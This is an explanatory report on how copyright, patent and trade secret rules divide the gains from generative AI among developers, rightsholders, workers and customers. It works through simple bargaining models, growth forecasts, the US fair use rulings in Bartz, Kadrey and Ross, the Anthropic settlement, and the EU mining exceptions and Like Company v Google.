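# How rules on owning AI training data, model outputs and AI-made inventions could decide who gains from AI

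## How ownership rules divide the gains from AI

A generative AI model learns patterns from a very large body of existing material, its training data, and uses them to produce text, images, sound or code. People made most of that material, and somebody usually owns the copyright in it. AI developers, the companies that train models and sell access to them, have gathered much of it from the web without asking or paying. Their customers use the models to write reports, make advertisements, develop products and sometimes invent things. At each step, the law may let somebody demand payment or withhold permission. Much of that law is unsettled. Rightsholders have filed dozens of copyright suits against developers in the United States alone, and countries disagree about whether anyone owns what a model produces.

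Ownership rules (copyright, patents, trade secrets and related contracts) divide AI's gains among those with some claim to them. Over time, they also affect the size of those gains, because few people invest in work that others may take for free, and others can't build on work that its owner withholds.

### Following one dollar

Suppose a marketing firm pays a developer one dollar for AI-written copy that is worth four dollars to the firm. The firm gains three dollars, before anyone divides the dollar it paid. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the value that users, including businesses, get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) cites an American estimate that this surplus is more than ten times the AI industry's revenue. The marketing firm may keep its three dollars as profit, or competition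 may force it to cut its own prices, which would pass some of the gain to its customers.

A customer's dollar goes first to the developer. Peukert reports that staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of several leading models from 2020 to 2023, computing hardware for 47 to 65 percent, and energy for 2 to 6 percent. The estimate did not list data as a separate cost. These are shares of development cost, not of what customers paid, and answering customers' requests takes more computing. So a good part of the dollar goes to chip makers and data centre owners, who can charge high prices as long as their product is scarce.

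Creators and rightsholders are often different people. A songwriter creates a song, but a publisher or label may own the copyright and collect the fee. Platforms that gather other people's posts or pictures can also sell access to them. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 data transactions and found only six that mentioned any share of revenue for contributors.

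Workers have a claim on the gains from AI through their wages but rarely through ownership, since an employer usually owns the copyright in what its staff write on the job. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy where building AI itself takes labour. In its model, workers who help to build AI see their wages rise with its productivity. Workers whom AI can replace compete with it directly, so their wages fall as its price falls. This implies that a rule that made AI more expensive, for instance by adding a royalty, would slow the fall in those workers' wages, at customers' expense. Workers already bargain from a weak position. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) notes that labour's share of American national income has dropped markedly since the 1980s.

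Whatever remains after these payments is the developer's profit, and at times there is none.

### The rights and what they attach to

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt a work of expression such as an article, a photograph or a computer program. It arises automatically and typically lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. It does not cover facts or ideas, so a newspaper can stop a rival from reprinting its report of a flood but not from reporting the flood.

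A patent is an exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, generally for 20 years from the application. A government office grants it after an examination, and the inventor must publish how the invention works. Unlike copyright, a patent binds even someone who invents the same thing independently. A trade secret is valuable information that a business takes reasonable care to keep confidential. The law forbids stealing it, but anyone may discover it independently, and protection ends once the secret is generally known. A licence is permission from the owner of a right, usually for a price and on conditions.

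The economic case for such rights is that creative and technical work costs a lot to make and almost nothing to copy. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025), a volume by economists for the US Copyright Office, explains that copiers who didn't pay to make the original can push its price down to the cost of a copy, so the creator may never recover the investment. An exclusive right prevents this by allowing a higher price, but the higher price shuts out some readers and raises costs for later creators who want to build on the work. AI developers are among those later creators, and they use existing work on an enormous scale.

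| | Rights that can attach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Copyright in each work; secrecy or contract terms for material behind a login | Facts and ideas are free to all; exceptions such as US fair use may permit copying |
| Trained model | Trade secrecy over its parameters; patents on technical methods; copyright in the surrounding code | Publishing the parameters ends their secrecy; copyright in them is doubtful, since no person writes them |
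| Output | Copyright, if a person contributed enough of the expression; contract terms between developer and customer | The required human contribution differs by country |
| Invention made with AI | A patent, if a human being qualifies as the inventor; otherwise trade secrecy | A patent requires disclosure; secrecy fails once others work the invention out |

A developer's right to secrecy can lower the value of other people's copyright. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* that developers often keep their data and methods confidential, and that copyright is hard to enforce when nobody outside the company knows which works it used.

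### How a right becomes income

An ownership right earns its holder money only if someone would rather pay for access than do without. The amount depends on what each side would have if negotiations failed.

Suppose a developer can earn 100 from a model trained with a newspaper's archive and 80 from one trained without it, and that negotiating costs nothing. If the law permits free use, the developer earns 100 without a deal and the newspaper gets nothing. If the newspaper may refuse, then without a deal the developer earns only 80 and the newspaper still gets nothing, so a deal adds 20 to their combined earnings. With equal bargaining power they split that 20 equally, which gives the newspaper 10 and leaves the developer with 90. If the developer were a monopsony, the one dominant buyer of such archives, it could push the price lower. With four fifths of the bargaining power, it would pay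 only 4.

While the law remains unclear, neither side can be sure who would win in court if they fail to reach a deal. If both sides give the newspaper an even chance of winning, and legal fees are negligible, its claim is worth about 5.

Economists call this approach Nash bargaining, and *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) applies it to one content owner and one developer. In Gans's model, the two agree on the same use of the content whatever the law is, and the legal rule changes only the payment. Suppose that training on the archive would cost the newspaper 25 in lost subscriptions, because readers could get its stories from the AI model, while the developer would gain only 20. The archive then stays out of the AI model under either rule. With a right to refuse, the newspaper refuses and no money changes hands. Under free use, it would pay the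 developer between 20 and 25 to leave the archive alone.

In practice a model learns from millions of sources. Suppose ten newspapers own archives so similar that any one of them raises the model's earnings from 80 to 100 and a second adds nothing. Each owner can refuse, but the developer can go to another, so competition drives the price towards the owner's cost of supplying the archive, which is close to zero because the archive already exists. The developer keeps nearly all of the 20 in added earnings. If the ten could bargain as a group and withhold every archive at once, the developer would earn only 80 without a deal, and the group would get 10, half of the added earnings, or 1 per newspaper.

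Large training collections look more like this case than like the single archive. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the marginal value of a single work in a huge collection is often close to zero, so even a short email exchange about a licence costs more than the licence is worth. How much an owner can charge depends on how easily developers can replace the source. The economists in the volume that Lutes edited consider a case in which developers need a licence for newspapers but not for online forums. Newspapers could then charge only for whatever a model lost by learning about current events from forum posts instead.

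*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which works overlap, so a creator who sells her work also sells part of what is in other people's. In the model, a dominant buyer underpays all creators, and underpays the most original ones by the most because it prefers representative data. This theoretical result goes against the usual expectation that scarce things fetch more, so it needs to be tested against actual prices.

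The opposite problem arises when every owner is indispensable. Suppose that the model's value stays at 80 unless the developer gets two archives, which together add 20, and that the developer signs and pays the owners one after the other. Once it has paid the first owner, the second can block the whole gain and so can get half of it, 10. The developer expects this, so it has only 10 to split with the first owner, and each of them ends up with 5. With five such owners, the developer would keep about 0.6. Each owner does best by signing last, so all of them have a reason to wait, and the deal may never happen. A general-purpose model seldom depends this heavily on particular works. The danger is greater for a song with several co-writers and a separate right in the recording, or for a product that many patents cover.

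A developer that pays a fee for training data may recover some of it by charging customers more. The share it recovers is called pass-through. If the fee is 10 and the developer collects 7 of it through higher prices, pass-through is 70 percent. Peukert concludes that end users bear most of the cost of copyright royalties. In Gans's model, the fee is a single lump sum and does not affect prices. A charge on every answer raises prices, while a fixed fee does so only if it is high enough to drive some developers out of the market. Free training data make AI cheaper for customers when developers compete hard, but otherwise developers keep the saving.

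### Dividing the gains and changing their size

For an archive that already exists, replacing free use with a right to refuse shifts 10 from the developer to the newspaper and leaves the total at 100. Economists call this a transfer, which may be fair or unfair but doesn't change how much anyone produces.

A right to refuse can also affect whether the newspaper produces next year's reporting. Suppose that reporting would again add 20 to the model's earnings and cost 6 to produce, and that the newspaper has no other income. Under free use nobody pays for the reporting, so the newspaper does not produce it and the total is 80. With a right to refuse, the newspaper expects a fee of 10 and spends 6 on the reporting, and the total after costs is 94, which is 14 more than under free use. If the reporting cost 12, the right would no longer help, because a fee of 10 would not cover the cost even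 though the reporting would still be worth doing for the 20 it adds. And if negotiating the licence cost 25, a right to refuse would keep the archive out of the model, and the 20 it adds would be lost.

The works that already exist are a stock, and the new works made each year are a flow. Peukert argues that copyright's economic purpose is to encourage the flow, not to guarantee income from the stock. On that view, a large payment for existing works could be poor policy if little of the money encouraged new work.

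Gans's formulas illustrate how copyright can affect the quality of content. Suppose a model's users can get an owner's content through the model, without buying it, 20 percent of the time (a leakage limit of 0.2 in his notation), and good content is moderately useful in training (a training benefit of 0.5). The owner then chooses a quality of 0.20 if developers may use the content freely and 0.35 under copyright. These illustrative numbers apply to an owner who can negotiate with the developer in advance. Gans rules out such negotiations for a model trained on the whole web. Full copyright then keeps the content out of training, and whether that is better than free use depends on how much the content helps the model and how much harm the owners suffer. A statutory licence, which lets developers use all works at a price set by a public authority, is one attempt to avoid choosing between the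 two.

Many people also write, paint or program for pleasure, for recognition or for other paying customers, which weakens the link between payment and new work. The link is also weaker when a publisher keeps the whole fee, because the fee then has little effect on whether the author writes another book.

### What economic forecasts assume about ownership

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth and wages differ enormously. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the main ones and calls their results "radically assumption-sensitive". Technical assumptions, such as how easily machines can replace people and how hard new ideas are to find, usually get much more attention than assumptions about ownership.

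Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. In the long run, if machines do every kind of work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is all human labour measured by the computing power needed to replicate it, and A is the output from one unit of computing. As Q grows and H does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero and the share of those who own computing power rises towards 100 percent. Wages stay positive.

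Restrepo describes AGI as a recipe. He assumes competitive markets in which computing power and labour each receive what they add to output, and under his equation those payments use up all of Y, leaving no income for whoever owns the recipe or the data behind it. He also assumes, without saying so, that the law lets everyone with computing power use the recipe for free. If one company kept it as a trade secret, it could charge the owners of data centres, much as the newspaper charged the developer, up to the difference between what their machines earn with the recipe and without it. Labour's share might well still shrink, but the company would collect some of the income that would otherwise go to the owners of computing power. Restrepo does explicitly discuss the ownership of computing power, and suggests that society could treat it as a public resource and share out the returns.

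Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a different starting point and find slower change. Production depends on many tasks, and the ones machines do badly hold back the rest. Jones (2026) makes the same "weak links" argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes explode around 2060. Capital's share of private business income was 42 percent in 2023. In their simulations of the historical pattern, that share can settle near 37 percent, fall to zero or rise to 100 percent, depending on whether some tasks always need people.

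New ideas drive the growth in that forecast, and a fixed fraction of output funds the research that produces them. The fraction stays the same whether or not inventors can get patents, and all producers benefit from the ideas without paying a licence fee. These assumptions matter for the size of the gains as well as their division, because in the equation that Jones and Tonetti use, the flow of new ideas is proportional to research spending. A legal change that cut such spending by a tenth would at first cut the flow of ideas by a tenth too. Restrepo likewise begins by assuming that a constant fraction of computing power goes to science, and does not specify who would pay for it or what rights they would get over the results.

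Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about wages, which they conclude can rise while labour's share of income falls. They too assume a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output. Under these assumptions, the owner of an idea earns no separate income from it.

Splitting income into labour and capital also hides much of what ownership rules do. National accounts generally count both a publisher's licence fees and a developer's profits as income from capital. A court ruling could therefore move billions from developers to publishers without changing the capital share in these forecasts, unless either group then changed how much it invested.

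## Whether training needs permission under US copyright law

How much the newspaper could charge for its archive depended on which rule a court would apply, and American rightsholders and developers still do not know. Training makes copies of works, and doing so without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Developers rely on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts apply it case by case, and under the Copyright Act they must consider four factors:

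1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work, with more protection for creative works than for factual ones;
3. how much of the work the user copied;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together, without a formula, and the developer has to prove its defence. A developer that loses can often carry on if it pays for a licence.

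Two judges in the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled on the training of language models within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup heard a claim by three authors whose books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria heard a similar claim by thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. A third case, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025), began earlier and concerned a legal search engine. Judge Bibas ruled against the start-up Ross Intelligence, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision on 29 September 2026.

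The table shows which side each factor favoured. Alsup judged the copies Anthropic used for training separately from its library of pirated books.

| Factor | Bartz, training copies | Bartz, pirated library | Kadrey, training | Ross, trial court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Ross |
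| Market effect | Anthropic | Authors | Meta, for lack of contrary evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Fair use? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the three training disputes, the side that won on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market won the case. The authors won on the second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, against both Anthropic and Meta, but this helped them little. Copying whole books did not defeat either developer's fair use defense, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one, and hardly any of the text could reach the public. Experts on both sides tried to make Llama reproduce the authors' books and never got more than about 50 words at a time. Neither case was about outputs that resemble a protected work, which raise a separate claim.

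### Whether training is transformative

A use is transformative when it gives the copied material a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original. Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative". The authors had argued that training a model on their books was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that people may have to pay to get a book but don't pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also complained that the models had memorised the creative parts of their work. Alsup assumed this was true, but Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and the authors did not claim that any had reached users. He considered anyone free to use what Claude had learned about grammar, composition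 and style.

Chhabria also found training highly transformative, but he didn't think a model was much like a reader. During training, a model predicts a missing word, checks the prediction and adjusts itself, billions or trillions of times. Meta had also built a tool that anybody could use to edit an email, translate a text or write software, which is different from giving a book to one student. Because anybody could use it, the tool could greatly increase the amount of new expression, which helped Meta on the first fair use factor. But its wide availability also made Llama a bigger threat to authors on the fourth.

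Meta argued that it had taken only statistical information about language, which nobody owns. Chhabria replied that those statistics record how authors express ideas through word choice and word order. He contrasted Meta's use of books with Google's book search, which an appeals court had allowed in 2015. The search engine would work equally well on books full of gibberish, whereas a language model needs good writing. He also considered Meta's forecast that generative AI would bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, but this did not outweigh the new purpose. He added that a model designed specifically to produce substitutes for the books in its training data would have a weaker claim to be transformative. By that reasoning, a general assistant has a stronger claim than a product built to write romance novels.

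### The Third Circuit and the legal search engine

Ross's use of other people's work came much closer to simply replacing it. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw publishes court opinions, which anyone is free to copy, and headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by its editors. Ross wanted to build a search engine that could answer legal questions in plain language. According to the law firm Finnegan, Ross first asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused. A contractor then wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions and graded how well each passage answered it. The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, and the trial court found that they had undeniably copied 2,243 of them.

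In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose. Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched.

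She also pointed out that Ross's system "was not a generative AI". It found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. Alsup had made the same distinction a year earlier, when the authors in Bartz cited the trial court's ruling against Ross. He thought the closer parallel to Claude would be a tool that learned from legal texts and produced new legal writing. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that Ross competed more directly with the owner of the material than those companies do.

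Film studios, record labels and publishers filed briefs backing Thomson Reuters in the appeal, while technology trade groups and library associations backed Ross, according to the list in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which speaks for rightsholders, Madigan (2026) presents the ruling as a warning to the whole industry in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the headnotes should never have been protected by copyright. Under the merger doctrine, nobody can own a wording when there are only a few ways to state the idea behind it, and a headnote often closely follows the judge's own words.

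*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) gives the strongest reading of the ruling, reporting that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The holding Montgomery-Reeves announces is much narrower and rests on Ross's similar purpose and its plan to compete. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the same court had sided with a copier only months earlier, in April 2026, when it found that UpCodes had made transformative use of copyrighted technical standards.

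Still, the reasoning about direct competition could apply to other AI cases. A newspaper might argue that a chatbot that answers questions about current events competes directly with its articles, while a novelist would find that harder to argue about a chatbot that mostly drafts emails and code. Copyright lawyers expect rightsholders to test the ruling in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

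### Market dilution

Market dilution is harm to the market for a work caused by many competing AI-made works that do not copy it. If a reader buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one, the novelist loses a sale even though the AI book contains none of her sentences. Chhabria thought that copyright holders would often win on the fourth factor with this argument, and therefore win the case.

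He expected some creators to suffer much more than others. People buy Agatha Christie's books because she wrote them, but AI-written mysteries could crowd out an unknown crime writer before she finds readers. News reports and gardening guides, which people read mainly for information, are more exposed to this competition than memoirs.

The relevant harm is also smaller than the total sales lost to AI. Chhabria compared a world where developers train on copyrighted books with one where they train only on other material. Suppose a novelist would lose 1,000 sales a year to a model trained only on books whose copyright has expired, and 1,500 to one also trained on copyrighted books. The harm from training on copyrighted books is then 500 sales a year. Meta defended copying whole books by arguing that they made Llama better, but this defense can work against a developer, because the more the books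 improve a model's writing, the more of the competition results from copying them.

Meta, supported by a group of law professors, answered that only infringing outputs should count as harm, since copyright has never stopped a rival from writing another book on the same subject. Courts had also allowed video game companies to copy a console maker's code to make competing games. Chhabria distinguished those cases because the game companies needed only the functional details of the code, while a model benefits from the authors' expression. He did not think it mattered that dilution had never decided a case before, because a single imitator seldom does much damage, whereas one model can generate millions of competing works.

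Alsup assumed that a flood of competing works would come but gave it no weight. He wrote that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also lead to an explosion of competing works, and that copyright exists to advance original writing, not to protect authors from competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because teaching schoolchildren doesn't enable one person to produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) called Alsup's analysis thoughtful and well reasoned. In May 2025, before either ruling, the US Copyright Office had released a report on generative AI training that supported Chhabria's position, though courts don't have to follow it. The report concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that dilution should count as market harm, though it acknowledged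 that this was uncharted territory.

Chhabria's point about scale explains why the damage might be large, but not why copyright should protect anyone against books that copy nothing. For that he relies on the law's purpose, which is to keep people writing, so the strength of his argument depends on the evidence that AI competition reduces the flow of new work.

The thirteen authors had almost no such evidence. They left dilution out of their complaint, and later relied on an expert who cited press reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon. Nobody showed that Llama could write such books, that they competed with Silverman's memoir or the plaintiffs' other works, or how many sales were at stake. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but warned that the result might be "in significant tension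 with reality". Most of the thirteen were well-known writers, who probably have the least to fear from dilution. A news publisher or a little-known genre novelist with good records of their sales would have a better chance of proving it.

### Whether lost licence fees count as harm

Rightsholders' simpler argument about harm is that they lost the licence fees developers could have paid but did not. The usual objection is that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes the developer owed a fee, which is the question the court has to answer. In every fair-use dispute the owner could have charged for the use, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

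Both California judges accepted the objection. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop but held that such a market "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". Chhabria also considered it irrelevant whether the market existed. Bibas had reached the opposite conclusion in the case against Ross. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes his view that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

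Part of this disagreement comes from the first factor, the purpose of the use. In 1994 the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees against Texaco, an oil company that had photocopied journal articles for its scientists, because a working system for selling such licences already existed. Alsup read that case as concerning a use that the copyright owner was already entitled to control. The rule that Chhabria applied excludes only fees for transformative uses. Bibas did not consider Ross's use transformative, so under that rule he could count the lost fee without circular reasoning. The dispute over fees therefore depends mostly on whether the use is transformative, and developers who win on that point should also win on fees.

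The Copyright Office wanted to give licensing more weight, concluding in its report that the fourth factor should count against unlicensed use where developers can get the material they need through a licensing market. Publishers can now point to actual licensing deals, but these are weaker evidence of a market than they appear because, as in the newspaper example, a fee agreed while the law is unclear reflects the risk of losing in court as well as the archive's value. If courts treated such deals as proof of a market, each one would strengthen the next owner's claim, and developers would have a reason not to sign the first. If courts ignore them, however, rightsholders have to prove dilution, which requires far more evidence.

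### How damages put a price on the rule

Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use, but the company still agreed to pay $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained many of its books. It downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, and its chief executive wrote of avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Later it bought millions of printed books and scanned them. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. He held that the pirated library was not fair use because Anthropic kept the copies for any future purpose, including copies it had decided never to use for training.

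Chhabria disagreed about how to analyse downloads. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, after discussing spending up to $100 million on licences and then abandoning negotiations. Chhabria judged the downloading by its eventual purpose, training, and so treated it as transformative too. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books by using file-sharing software, which often uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it.

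The pirated library exposed Anthropic to statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving loss. A court may award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 works covered by the settlement, the total could have been anywhere from about $362 million to about $72 billion.

| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
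|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement, which according to Mills was approved in July 2026, is about four times the minimum award and 2 percent of the maximum. A developer facing a large copyright class action has a strong reason to settle even if it thinks the worst outcome is unlikely. In this case, a 5 percent chance of the maximum award would alone amount to an expected loss of $3.6 billion.

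Statutory damages also change the bargain over works that a developer has already used. Suppose that the newspaper's archive added 20 to a model's earnings, and that the newspaper has an even chance of winning 60 in damages. Its claim is worth 30, which is more than the archive added. The developer can't avoid the claim by dropping the archive, because the copying has already happened. For the same reason, $3,109 is a poor guide to a book's value as training data. It is the price of settling a piracy claim, and Anthropic could have bought most of these books for a tiny fraction of it.

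Lawyers' fees and costs come out of the fund before anyone else gets paid. In December 2025 the lawyers for the class asked for $300 million, a fifth of the fund. That would leave about $2,490 per work before other costs. For most trade and university press books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, or roughly $1,240 each. Authors who hold all the rights, as many self-published ones do, keep the whole payment. For educational books, the split depends on the contract.

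Nobody is paid for most of the seven million copies, because many were duplicates and the class covered only books that had a standard identifying number and were registered on time with the US Copyright Office. Without timely registration, an owner generally has to prove an actual loss, which for one book may be little more than the price of a copy. The rule favours professionally published American books over foreign and informal writing, regardless of how much each contributed to the model.

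The payment settles claims about past conduct but gives Anthropic no licence for future training. If other courts follow Alsup, developers will only have to buy one lawful copy of each book they train on. If they find that training itself infringes, the same statutory amounts apply to every registered work in the training data. The minimum for a million works would be $750 million.

### Whom the rulings bind, and the cases still open

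A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so Alsup's view of training has no more authority than Chhabria's. The Kadrey decision affects only the thirteen authors who sued, and other writers whose books Meta used can still bring the same claim with better evidence.

Federal trial courts must follow the appeals court for their region, so those in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must now follow the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross, though they may find that a generative model is different. Delaware matters because many American companies, including leading AI developers, have incorporated there, and a rightsholder can generally sue a company in its state of incorporation. A judge may then transfer the case to another region, where the local appeals court's reading of the law would apply.

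California belongs to the Ninth Circuit, which has not yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The settlement ended Bartz before that court could review Alsup's ruling on training. Chhabria's decision left the distribution claim unresolved, and a losing party normally cannot appeal until there is a judgment on all its claims. Only the Supreme Court could settle the question for the whole country. Until it does, a disagreement between circuits would affect developers everywhere, because they train a model once and sell it nationally. They would have to satisfy the strictest court or risk losing there.

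As of November 2026, the largest pending group of cases is in New York, where one judge is handling the combined suits by authors and news publishers, including the *New York Times*, against OpenAI and Microsoft. An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which decided the Texaco case and later held that lost fees for a transformative use don't count as market harm. The suits also involve news articles, which Chhabria considered especially vulnerable to dilution, and the New York court doesn't have to follow either California judge.

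Music may be an even better test of dilution, since AI song generators mainly produce songs. The major record labels sued two companies that make these generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. By the end of November 2025, Universal had settled with Udio and Warner had settled with both, while Universal and Sony were still suing Suno. Music publishers led by Concord also sued Anthropic over song lyrics. In March 2025, a California judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the suit continued.

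Some rightsholders have added a claim that may avoid the argument about fair use. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a work, and it provides for damages of $200 to $2,500 per act. The labels accuse Suno of breaking YouTube's protection to download songs, and Mills reports that Canadian news publishers brought a similar claim against Anthropic in October 2026. Bypassing a barrier is a separate offence from copying, and courts have not agreed on whether fair use can excuse it. In December 2025 the judge in the OpenAI cases rejected such a claim over robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, because the file does not block them. If claims about stronger barriers succeed, owners could charge for access to works behind a paywall even where training is fair use, while works on the open web would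 stay free to copy.

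## Training rules in other countries and how far they reach

American judges decide case by case, after the copying has happened, whether a developer needed permission. The European Union and Japan settled much of the question in advance by writing copyright exceptions for computer analysis of works. Each country's copyright law generally covers only what happens in its own territory, so a developer can to some extent choose which rules apply by choosing where to train.

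### The European exceptions and the opt-out

The EU's exceptions come from a 2019 copyright directive, which predates today's chatbots. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" that extracts information, such as patterns and trends, from digital text and data. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders cannot opt out of this exception, even by contract. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Rightsholders can opt out of Article 4, and a developer then needs a licence.

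The research exception can also help companies indirectly. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court applied it to LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled a huge public list of images and captions. The court did so even though commercial developers also used the list. A company that copies the images for training still has to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs.

For material on the web, an opt-out should be machine-readable. The usual tool is robots.txt, which the American judge in the OpenAI cases treated as a mere request. In Europe the same request can have legal force, because Article 4 permits the copying only if the rightsholder has not objected. But robots.txt applies to a whole website rather than to individual works, so a novelist can't use it to protect an extract on a bookshop's site. It also comes too late for models that developers have already trained. Publishers and creators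 call the opt-out unworkable, according to *Sustainable models* (2025), a note by the intellectual property law firm EIP.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds two copyright duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, and a public summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary asks large developers to list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken, so the list may not tell a photographer with a small site whether a developer used her pictures. The Act gives rightsholders no payment, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

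### Like Company v. Google

Like Company v Google is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs free, ad-funded Hungarian news sites, sued Google over the use of its articles by the chatbot Gemini, originally called Bard, between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on a right, separate from copyright, that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over the online use of their publications by internet services. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

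Advocates general are independent advisers who propose a solution before the judges deliberate. On 3 November 2026 one of them, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court not to answer the training questions because they were hypothetical. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that the right Like Company relied on would not cover training anyway, because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

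Szpunar still discussed training, but warned that some of these views were provisional. He thought the mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works without permission. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar said developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical barriers, and must respect opt-outs. He accepted robots.txt as an opt-out, along with Google-Extended, a setting that lets a site refuse AI training by Google. He thought even a sentence in a site's terms of use might be enough, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

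Chatbot answers are a separate matter. Gemini uses retrieval, which means that it fetches current web pages when a user asks a question and builds its answer from them. Szpunar considered this an online use, but the publishers' right protects only the way an article is written and not the facts it reports. In his view a chatbot may infringe the right to control copying in two situations:

- it reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall;
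- its answer reuses the article's wording or form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

If the chatbot's answers do the latter systematically, its provider may also infringe the separate right to make the article available to the public. The provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it fails to take credible and effective measures against them.

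Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for the company, though Google would probably win this case under Szpunar's test. Like Company gave one example, in which a user asked Gemini to summarise the dolphin article and the answer described a 25-metre pool and worried critics, none of which were in the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar thought this answer did not appear to infringe. But he rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to all have silently agreed to their use by chatbots. If a chatbot retells a free site's facts in new words, the site's readers may stay away, but his test gives the site little protection because it has no paywall and the chatbot has not copied its wording.

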